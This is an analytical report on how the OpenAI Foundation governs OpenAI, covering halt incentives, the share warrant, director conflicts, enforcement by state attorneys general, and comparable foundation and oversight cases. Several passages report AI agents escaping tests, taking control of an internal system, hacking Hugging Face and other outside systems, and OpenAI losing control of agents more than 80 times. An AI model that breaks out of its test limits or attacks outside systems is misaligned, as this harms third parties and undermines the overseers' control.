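The 10 percent figure is only an assumption, and the one recent case suggests it may be too high for an ordinary delay. Less than six weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, investors valued the company 47 percent higher than in March. The valuation was about 11 percent below OpenAI's original target, but Nairametrics attributes the smaller round to market conditions and concerns about spending on AI infrastructure. If the Committee forced a halt on unwilling managers, investors would probably be more alarmed, because they would see that a charity would overrule the business.

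Even a loss of $28 billion would make little difference to the Foundation's grants. At $1 billion a year, $279 billion would last almost three centuries, so the Foundation would not have to cancel anything it has announced. The loss would matter more to directors who plan to spend many times $1 billion a year, or who dislike seeing the Foundation's wealth fall, as boards do. Taylor has publicly argued that the company's success will fund the charity's work.

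Halting a model can also protect the value of the Foundation's shares. Suppose that halting a model costs 10 percent of the company's value, while releasing it risks an accident that would halve that value. On money alone, halting is the better choice if the risk is above 20 percent. At a 5 percent risk, a shareholder would release the model, even if most of the harm fell on people who own no shares. The Foundation's quarter stake gives it a financial reason to prevent accidents only to the extent that they would lower the company's value, but a charity for all of humanity should care about the rest of the harm as well.

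### Whether directors may count the loss

The mission-only rule may not stop directors from protecting the Foundation's wealth. It bars the Committee from weighing stockholders' interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder, but one that will spend its money on the mission. A conscientious director could think that having $19 billion less for curing diseases is a loss to humanity, and that the rule lets directors consider such losses. Nothing in the published wording clearly rules this out. That director might feel no shame about protecting money for Alzheimer's research, even if they would be ashamed to protect Microsoft's profits.

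The argument is much weaker once the director considers when the Foundation would have spent the money. At $1 billion a year from a holding of $190 billion, it would not reach the last $19 billion for about 170 years. The director would have to weigh that distant loss against harm that a dangerous model could do this year. A Foundation spending $20 billion a year would have a better reason to hesitate over a halt, because it would spend the money much sooner.

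Apart from the Foundation's wealth, directors might have a personal financial interest in the company. The independence test for the company's directors does not mention shares, and no published term of the recapitalization is known to forbid directors from owning them. OpenAI's rule was clearer in 2019, when it created the capped-profit subsidiary. It said that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and that directors with stakes could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

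Two current directors reportedly have nothing to lose in this way. Christiano has said that he owns no OpenAI shares, and the leaked ownership table shows none for Altman. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who is not on the board, testified that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. A 10 percent fall in their value would cost him about $3 billion.

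Outsiders have the advantage of no personal stake in the decision, but that advantage would be easy to lose. Public companies usually pay their outside directors partly in shares. If OpenAI did so after a public offering, the dual directors on the Committee would acquire a personal stake in every release they reviewed. The Foundation could avoid this by paying them in cash.

### The warrant

The warrant gives the Foundation additional shares if the company's share price after 15 years is more than ten times a starting price. A tenfold rise in that time requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this target encourages the Foundation to favour speed when caution would better serve the public, and that it could bias the Committee's decisions about releases.

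The company's valuation rose from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in just over a year, but part of that increase was $122 billion paid in by new investors. The company was worth $730 billion before that money arrived and $852 billion after, so its share price has risen about 2.1 times (730 ÷ 500 × 1,250 ÷ 852), ignoring any shares issued to staff. If the tenfold rise counts from the October 2025 price, the share price now needs to grow only about 12 percent a year for the remaining 14 years.

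The warrant rewards risk because it pays nothing if the share price ends below the target, whether the company narrowly misses or collapses. OpenAI explains that the Foundation receives more shares the further the price ends above the target, so just passing it would bring in very little. For example, a cautious strategy might be certain to multiply the share price by 9, while a reckless one has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or by 2. Both average 9, so a holder of ordinary shares who cared only about the average would be indifferent. But the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious strategy and a great deal half the time under the reckless one.

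The warrant also magnifies the cost of delay. Suppose the company's share price is on course to reach 12 times its starting price, and a halt costs the company three months of growth. The final price would be about 11.5 times the starting price, so ordinary shares would be worth about 4 percent less. The warrant would be worth about a quarter less if its value depends on how far the share price ends above 10 times the starting price.

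These examples assume that directors consider the warrant when they vote on a model, but they have several reasons not to. It pays out in 2040, when most of them will have left the board. A company can recover from halting one release over 14 years, but it may not recover from a catastrophe. The Foundation's rights to shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, about a sixth of its holdings, so its ordinary shares create a much larger incentive.

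Not For Private Gain's objection also applies to the earlier arrangement it favors. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit stood to gain mainly by receiving all profits above the investors' caps, which would have been worth something only if the company succeeded on an extraordinary scale. That rewarded risk at least as strongly as the warrant does, but the old board had to put the mission first in every decision.

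This assessment could still change depending on how many shares the warrant covers, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose the warrant's economics. If the number is large, the incentive will grow as the share price approaches the target, and it will be strongest in the late 2030s, when the models may also be most dangerous.

### Whether selling shares would buy independence

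EyesOnOpenAI planned to press the Foundation to sell some of its shares and buy other investments, in case AI valuations collapse. The coalition is mainly worried about losing the charity's money, but diversifying would also help the Foundation oversee the company. How it would help depends on how many shares the Foundation sells.

The Foundation could end any dependence on gifts by selling about 7 percent of its shares, which would raise about $20 billion at the November valuation. If it put that money into other investments and spent 5 percent a year, it could pay for $1 billion of grants annually and any oversight staff it wanted, indefinitely, whatever the company thought of its decisions.

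Removing the conflict over a halt would take much more. For a 10 percent fall in the company's value to cost it $10 billion instead of $28 billion, the Foundation would have to sell nearly two-thirds of its shares. It would keep the power to appoint the company's directors but give up most of its claim on the company's future growth. If AGI proves as valuable as OpenAI expects, that claim is one of the few ways the public would share in the profits. The Foundation would also lose ordinary votes that may help protect directors from removal by other shareholders.

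The market could not absorb a sale of that size now. The largest sale so far, by employees, was $7 billion, and the company settled for a target of $15 billion to $20 billion in its latest round. Even the $20 billion sale would compete for investors with the company's own fundraising, which the company needs because it has more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The nine dual directors should want the charity to diversify, but their role at the company gives them reason to want it to wait.

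American tax law does not push the Foundation's board to diversify quickly. The law generally stops private foundations from owning more than about a fifth of a company's voting stock and taxes them on the excess, but the Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity. The exemption probably helps it keep control of the company, since the rule might otherwise have forced it to give up voting stock, but it also leaves the decision to diversify entirely to the board. In *Enterprise Foundations*, Jones discusses the rule and asks who makes sure that a charity owning a business uses its control for the public's benefit rather than for profit.

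The company plans a public offering for 2027, which would give the Foundation many more buyers for its shares but restrict when it could sell them. It is illegal to sell listed shares while holding important information that the public doesn't have, and the Foundation would hold such information if its Committee were considering a halt. It could not sell in the weeks when a halt looked likely and the shares were about to fall. The Foundation could avoid this problem by fixing a schedule of sales long in advance and keeping to it whatever the Committee learned. The schedule would have to be in place before the first difficult decision, and there is no public sign that the Foundation has one.

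## Who can make the Foundation use its powers?

If the Foundation never sold a share, hired no oversight staff and let every release go ahead, it would break few rules that an outsider could enforce. Its board fills its own vacancies, and it has no owners who could vote the directors out. If the directors do nothing, only a court can make them act, and very few people have the legal right to bring the case.

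### Who may go to court

The Foundation exists to benefit humanity, but members of the public can't sue its directors for neglecting that mission. The state attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose. This rule spares charities from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their decisions, but it leaves the beneficiaries dependent on one office's priorities. People can still sue over harm to themselves or their families. CalMatters reports that the parents of a California teenager did so in 2025 over his use of ChatGPT.

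The attorneys general of Delaware and California share the job of making the Foundation use its powers, because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Other people can only ask them to act. In an April 2025 petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website, outsiders urged California's attorney general, Bonta, to make sure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. He negotiated the memorandum instead. California's attorney general can also let a private party sue in the state's name, but is free to refuse.

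Directors have a stronger case for being allowed to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority for abandoning osteopathic medicine, the college's charitable purpose. Kolter and Christiano could cite that case if their colleagues abandoned the mission. Delaware courts may be less willing to hear such a suit. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director could not sue on a business corporation's behalf, partly because its shareholders could. That reasoning fits the Foundation poorly because it has no shareholders. It is unclear which state's rule would apply.

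An outvoted director can also take the cheaper step of reporting a suspected breach of duty to an attorney general. Directors normally have to keep board business confidential, but telling the official who legally supervises the charity is much easier to defend than telling a newspaper.

Donors can usually sue only if they kept a special interest in how the charity uses their gift. Few people could try this against the Foundation, which received almost no donations in 2024.

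Delaware's PBC statute lets the company's shareholders sue its directors, but only over how they balance profit against the public benefit. To sue, they need a 2 percent stake, worth about $25 billion at the November valuation. If the company listed its shares, the threshold would become 2 percent or $20 million of shares, whichever is less, and a pension fund worried about safety could easily afford that. But winning such a suit would not oblige the Foundation to use its vetoes or replace anyone.

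The Foundation has the best reason of any shareholder to bring such a case, and it owns enough shares to do so, but it would be suing nine of its own eleven directors.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk came closer than any other private person to enforcing the mission in court. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) included a claim for breach of charitable trust, which means using assets for something other than their dedicated charitable purpose. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the recapitalization.

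In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He sued in 2024 over changes that OpenAI said he should have noticed much earlier, and the time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed those claims. An antitrust question remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

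The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises, or whether the recapitalization had kept them. It did let a donor's claim reach trial, which most donors don't manage. A short time limit is a poor fit for this kind of complaint, because a charity can drift from its purpose so gradually that no single year gives a donor an obvious reason to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the defence that beat Musk would be much weaker against the state.

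Musk also tried to bring the state into his case by naming Bonta as a defendant, but a private plaintiff can't force an attorney general to take a side. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, arguing in part that the Eleventh Amendment protects states from such suits in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025).

### What California can demand

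The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the state regular access to OpenAI that no other outsider has by right. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also work with the office to provide "timely information about its operations". The paragraph doesn't name any documents or mention the Safety and Security Committee, but the state could still ask to meet Kolter.

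The Foundation must also give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission in its certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduce the rights of the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

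The 21 days begin only when the notice includes all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use up the time with a vague letter. The state can hire experts to review the change, and the Foundation has to pay their reasonable costs. For a merger or a rewritten certificate, this largely solves the problem of a small public office facing a company with many lawyers. But the clause covers only the four listed changes, so the state would have to pay for its own investigation if it suspected that the Committee had stopped asking questions.

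The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state would probably seek an order enforcing the promise, such as by requiring the missing notice or the appointment of the missing director. If the Foundation had approved a merger without notice, the state could ask the judge to suspend the merger. Damages would be hard to calculate because the loss would fall on the public.

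Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI left out something important, he could take the more drastic step of arguing that the promise no longer binds him and challenging the recapitalization itself. A judge would be reluctant to undo it now, because investors have since put more than $130 billion into the company.

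Delaware's published conditions include advance notice of significant governance changes, but no schedule of meetings. Its attorney general has broader powers under general law. The state's corporation law allows the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. A court would probably see revocation as a last resort, even though "nonuse" seems to describe a passive Foundation. Ending the charity would also leave a judge to decide who should get the Class N stock, so a threat to seek revocation is less believable than a threat to seek a modest order.

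### Whether the mission still includes safety

Any of these cases would depend partly on what the mission requires. In its 2023 tax return, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return omits "safely" and gives the current mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics took the deletion as a sign that OpenAI cared less about safety.

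The deletion matters less in law than it seems. A charity's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, defines its mission, and the memorandum preserves the mission as the certificate states it. The certificate already used the shorter wording, as did OpenAI's May 2025 letter to Bonta, so the new return may simply match the official text.

The certificate mentions safe distribution of the technology only as something the nonprofit "may" support. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission more strongly, as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

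In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that ensuring safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex (2025). A judge would not have to agree, but OpenAI could hardly claim to be surprised by this reading, because it accepted both states' terms for the recapitalization less than two months later.

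### What the states have done

State officials moved against OpenAI repeatedly in 2026, though mostly under laws that apply to any business. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued both OpenAI and the Foundation under the state's consumer protection law. It later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing its most advanced models unless a third party oversaw the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

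In August, after the Hugging Face breach, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in a letter to OpenAI. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed it could run them responsibly. Neither California nor Delaware is among the states listed in the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. The letter relied mainly on consumer protection and privacy law and was not binding.

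Alabama, one of the 15, went further on August 24, when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). He also issued a subpoena (Otto, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, 2026). On October 14, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that ChatGPT's design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

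California acted more slowly but is now pressing harder over the breach than any other state. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On November 16 he sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community.

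Bonta seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and asks for a court order to change its practices. That order would matter most because it could bind the Foundation as well as the company.

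OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google did also break into outside systems during tests, but none of those companies has a controlling charity that promised California it would put safety first.

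The suit is only indirectly about that promise. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum or of charitable trust, so the state could win without establishing whether the Committee had known about the warnings or tried to act on them. Consumer law is probably the easier route, because the state can point to harm and misleading statements without proving that directors breached their duties. Bonta may also be reluctant to have a court examine his own agreement. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's case (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition also complained that Altman, D'Angelo, Brockman and Sutskever had owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, and argued that California's rules on self-dealing by charity directors applied (ArcaMax).

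Still, the case could reveal how the Foundation's overseers behaved, because the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before a trial. It has good reason to ask for the Committee's minutes from May to July. Musk's failed suit produced most of what the public knows about how OpenAI's board works.

Delaware's attorney general is not publicly known to have opened an investigation or sued over the breach. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further AI development, according to the Russian trade site Sostav, but that suit would not make the Foundation use its powers.

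### How much the threat deters

The prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to make directors do their job. The best example is Christiano's appointment, which came seven weeks before a deadline the states had insisted on. Jennings and Bonta also got OpenAI to abandon its December 2024 plan without going to trial. In both cases OpenAI needed something from the states or had a precise promise to keep. It would be much harder for an attorney general to show that directors had breached a general duty to oversee the company.

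Courts also defer to directors. If the Committee studied a model carefully and approved it, a judge would almost certainly not ask whether the decision was right. Courts defer less when directors have conflicting interests. If the Foundation agreed to give up some of its rights to help a share offering, its nine dual directors might have to prove the deal was fair to the charity.

It is hard, but possible, to hold directors liable for inaction. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no system for hearing about food safety. Directors can also be liable if they have such a system and deliberately ignore its warnings. These rules come from business cases, but Delaware applies similar standards to charities.

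Under that test, the Foundation's best defence is that the Committee exists. If its members never heard in early July that agents had taken control of an internal system, a state could argue that the reporting system was inadequate. If they heard but let the tests resume on July 7, the state could argue that they ignored a warning. Either claim would require proof of bad faith, and one missed alert would probably not prove that.

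If the directors think the state would discover a neglected duty one time in three, sue in half of those cases and win half of its suits, they would expect to lose in court about one time in twelve. That threat barely deters them if the usual result of losing is an order to do what they should have done anyway. They may fear the lawsuit itself more, with its questioning under oath and its publicity, especially before the public offering planned for 2027. OpenAI would have to disclose a suit attacking the recapitalization in the documents that investors read before they buy.

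Secrecy makes discovery less likely. California has an agreement that promises it timely information, but it still had to use subpoenas. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered them with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has ruled on the dispute. If the complaint is accurate, the meetings have given the state less than the memorandum seems to promise.

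California also has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that $366 billion in AI-related venture capital came to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI could threaten to leave, although it would have to give 21 days' notice. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that the money does not stop the state from acting, at least after a public scandal. It might have more influence in a less public dispute over whether the Committee is asking enough questions.

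Much also depends on who the attorneys general are. Bonta and Jennings remain in office until January 2027, and on November 3, 2026, voters in both states chose attorneys general for the next four years. California's memorandum binds whoever holds the office, but the two parties can end it by written consent. A future attorney general who found it too strict could therefore agree with OpenAI to cancel it without asking a judge.

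## How have similar arrangements worked elsewhere?

Attorneys general can do only so much, so the Foundation's control depends mostly on whether its directors choose to act. Charities have controlled companies for more than a century, and some of their boards have acted forcefully. In Denmark, foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations, according to Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018).

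### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's directors

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls the drugmaker that sells Ozempic and Wegovy. Its holding looks much like the OpenAI Foundation's. It has more than 25 percent of the shares and more than 70 percent of the votes, according to a press release (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025).

Novo Nordisk led the market for weight-loss drugs until its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it. In 2025 the foundation that controls the company removed its chief executive, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' Assets Fell 34% in 2025 As Its Namesake Drugmaker Struggled* (2026). The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the company's board as an observer. By October the foundation and the board disagreed about how many directors should go. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep some continuity,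 while the foundation wanted a much larger change, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

The foundation won because it had most of the votes. At a shareholders' meeting on November 14, the chair, the vice chair and five independent directors stepped down, 24 days after the dispute became public. Sørensen became the new chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

The foundation had good information about the business. Sørensen had run the drugmaker from 2000 to 2016, and the head of the foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, was already a director. Outsiders could easily see the trouble too, because the shares had fallen 56 percent in a year. *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025) quotes Sørensen calling the old board's slowness "a huge failure". The foundation also lost money, as Novo Holdings' assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion during 2025.

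The Novo case is good evidence that a charity with about a quarter of the shares can replace a large company's directors within weeks. The OpenAI Foundation could move even faster, because its board can remove directors without calling a shareholders' meeting. But the Novo foundation, like the other shareholders, stood to gain from a stronger business, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's hardest decisions would lower the value of its own shares. The Novo foundation also sided with the new chief executive against the directors, so it did not have to defy a popular leader as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

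Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the drugmaker, as Taylor chairs both OpenAI's foundation and its company. He plans to hold both posts for two or three years and told investors he does not want the arrangement to be permanent, BioSpace reported. According to *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026), Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6 percent of Novo Nordisk, abstained from voting on his appointment and again on his re-election, citing concerns about shareholder protection.

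Majken Schultz, who chairs the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, said the Novo foundation's intervention had confirmed that her foundation should go in the opposite direction. If her foundation has "red lines", she said, the brewer needs to understand them (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). An owner that explains its limits in advance can influence managers' plans without taking over the board, but it has to be willing to enforce those limits. The intervention probably made such warnings from other Danish foundations more believable.

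### Whether distance between the boards helps

The directors of a typical Danish industrial foundation choose their own successors and receive fixed pay, and outsiders can remove them only in extreme cases. Standard economic theory predicts that such directors will supervise their companies badly, yet the companies are about as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen therefore looked for differences among the foundations that might explain which ones supervise well.

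They studied 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half the votes. They gave each one a point for every feature that separated the foundation from the business or sharpened its view of how the business was doing:

- no more than two directors sat on both boards;
- private investors owned some of the shares;
- some of the shares traded on the stock exchange;
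- the foundation owned more than one company;
- the foundation had its own office;
- the foundation's charter included a general charitable purpose.

The maximum score was five, because a company could not earn the points for both private and listed shares. An earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called the underlying idea "managerial distance".

Each extra point of separation between a company and its foundation was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given an average return of 5 percent. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, and the rest earned 3.8 percent. The most profitable companies had some overlap, but no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, usually one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this keeps a board both independent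 and informed.

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, or 82 percent, also sit on the company's board. The Danish average was 55 percent, and 39 percent of the companies had complete overlap, so OpenAI's arrangement would not have been unusual there. But an eleven-member board would fall in the most profitable group only if one or two of its directors sat on both boards.

The study also found that each extra point multiplied the odds of a company replacing its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and that the link was stronger when profits were low. This may be one way distance works, since directors who do not help run a business may find it easier to admit that its leader is failing.

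Profits could lead to higher scores rather than the reverse, because a successful company can more easily afford outside directors and a separate office for its foundation. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. Those scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. That supports their explanation, but the effect almost disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. They gave that result little weight because the scores hardly changed. The result for shared directors alone was also weaker than for the whole index, so the study doesn't show that moving a few people off one board would by itself improve anything.

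The study's biggest limitation as a guide to OpenAI is that it measures profit. Danish foundations' charters usually require them to keep the founder's company successful, so a more attentive foundation board should produce a more profitable company. The OpenAI Foundation, however, sometimes has to accept lower profits. More distance from the company could help the foundation's directors see its safety record more clearly, but it could also make them think more like investors who own a quarter of the shares. The first effect seems more likely to matter for the mission, since directors who depend less on managers are better placed to enforce any purpose.

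Denmark's foundation-owned banks are closer to OpenAI in one way, because their worst failures came from taking too much risk. The law used to require more than half of a bank foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board. Of 17 savings associations that became stock corporations after 1988, only six survived to 2009. Some had failed in the financial crisis, and critics partly blamed weak monitoring by the foundations' directors. Parliament dropped the requirement for shared directors in 2011. Many banks without foundations also failed in those years, so sharing directors may have been only a small part of the problem.

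Broader evidence also suggests that foundation control need not harm a business. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed companies in more than 40 countries between 2001 and 2020 and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well as similar companies with other owners. Several Danish foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, paid for the research. Founders who choose foundation ownership may also differ from those who don't. In a result relevant to OpenAI's planned share offering, private foundation-owned companies invested more and earned more than listed ones, which Schröder and Thomsen link to outside shareholders' pressure for short-term earnings. In the Danish study, by contrast, companies with listed shares did better.

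### When Pennsylvania stopped the Hershey sale

A charity can also try to sell control of its company. On July 25, 2002, the Hershey Trust, which supports a boarding school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania, announced that it was exploring a sale of its stake in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods to diversify its assets. It owned about a third of the company and held about three-quarters of the votes, according to Education Week (2002). Hershey stock made up 58 percent of the trust's $5.4 billion in assets, PLANSPONSOR reported, so a fall in the share price could have badly hurt the school.

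Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale, as did the school's alumni and local residents. He asked a court to make the trustees explain why they should not need court approval. On September 4 Judge Warren Morgan barred them from any agreement that could commit them to selling. The trustees appealed, but the appeal court upheld the order in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). The trustees then settled and voted against selling, according to Komoroski.

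The trust announced its own plan, so nobody lacked information, and the dispute was over whom the trustees served. Their lawyer said that blocking a sale would stop them from doing their duty to the school, while the state said they also had a duty to the public. California would have an easier argument if the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up the Class N stock, since the mission already names all of humanity as the beneficiary.

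When Morgan lifted his order, he required the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell control, PLANSPONSOR reported. The California Attorney General's memorandum similarly requires 21 days' notice. The Hershey case suggests such notice can be enough if the attorney general is willing to go to court quickly.

Fisher had strong reasons to intervene, because he was running for governor and the sale was unpopular in a town that depended on the chocolate factory. But few voters would notice if the OpenAI Foundation let a safety power go unused. A judge can also forbid a sale much more easily than order directors to question managers harder. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can stop a charity from selling control, but weak evidence that it can make a passive charity use the control it has.

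Later events were less encouraging for outsiders who rely on a state's agreement with a charity. In 2003 the attorney general's office and the trust replaced a reform agreement they had signed the year before. The school's alumni association went to court to restore it, but in 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the association had no right to sue.

Diversifying would not force the OpenAI Foundation into the same choice, because it can sell ordinary shares and keep the Class N stock.

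### Boards that did not hear about danger

The Novo foundation and Pennsylvania's attorney general acted on public facts. Safety failures are harder to act on because the warnings often stay with staff. Delaware law addresses this through directors' duty of oversight, often called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. That duty was at issue in the lawsuit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

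Blue Bell's case shows how little a board can learn about problems its managers know of. Managers received ten reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in the year before the fatal outbreak, but the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them, according to VanHofwegen in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* lists the reporting systems that the complaint alleged were missing. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the *Marchand* test to Boeing's directors after two 737 Max airliners crashed and killed 346 people. The table compares what the shareholders alleged with what is publicly known about OpenAI.

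| System | Blue Bell | Boeing | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee responsible for safety | None | None for aircraft safety | The Committee |
| Regular board time for safety | None | None | Briefings on major releases, with no published schedule |
| A rule that managers must report dangers to directors | None | None | No published rule for incidents |

OpenAI clearly does better on the first row and perhaps on the second. The last row is still its weak point, even with the new escalation procedure.

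Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that nominal compliance did not mean the board itself was monitoring food safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). By the same reasoning, even if OpenAI's managers followed the Preparedness Framework perfectly, that would not show that the Committee was doing its job.

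Shareholders also alleged that Boeing's board had no safety oversight before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, and that it ignored warnings between that crash and the Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March, according to The D&O Diary (2021). OpenAI's directors are now in a similar position to Boeing's directors between the two crashes. Whatever the Committee knew before July 2026, it now knows that agents can escape a test and attack another company. If that happened again, a court would look closely at what the Committee's members had done since.

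Neither ruling found any director liable. Both let shareholders' lawsuits continue on the assumption that their allegations were true, and Jones Day saw no major change in the law. But Boeing's case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid it, so the directors had more reason to fear the publicity than the cost. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees. OpenAI made a similar addition to its board by appointing Christiano, and the dismissed researchers who wrote to the Committee in October would probably have welcomed an ombudsperson programme.

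In the Blue Bell ruling, the court also doubted that one director could fairly judge the chief executive, Paul Kruse, because the Kruse family had advanced the director's career and helped get a college building named after him. The director had no customer contract with Blue Bell of the kind critics object to at OpenAI. A court might therefore consider more than financial ties when deciding whether OpenAI's dual directors could judge Altman impartially.

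Blue Bell and Boeing closely resemble OpenAI in how information fails to reach a board, but less so in who can correct the problem. Their shareholders elected the directors, lost money when products failed, and could inspect records and sue. Blue Bell's shareholders also saw their stakes shrink when the company needed a rescue investment, as Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* recounts. At the OpenAI Foundation, holding directors accountable falls almost entirely to the state.

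### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an AI lab doesn't legally control itself. Google bought the London lab in 2014. Its leaders spent years asking for more independence, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful technology. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021).

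DeepMind's leaders had the opposite problem from the OpenAI Foundation's directors. They understood the technology better than almost anyone at Google, but they had no legal right to independence, because Alphabet owned the lab and chose who ran it. Alphabet reportedly saw no sense in letting go of a lab it had spent so much to develop, and DeepMind did not become independent. At OpenAI, the nonprofit still had legal control when investors wanted to end it, so the attorneys general had something to defend. The Foundation's formal powers therefore matter more than critics sometimes allow, even if its directors have seldom used them.

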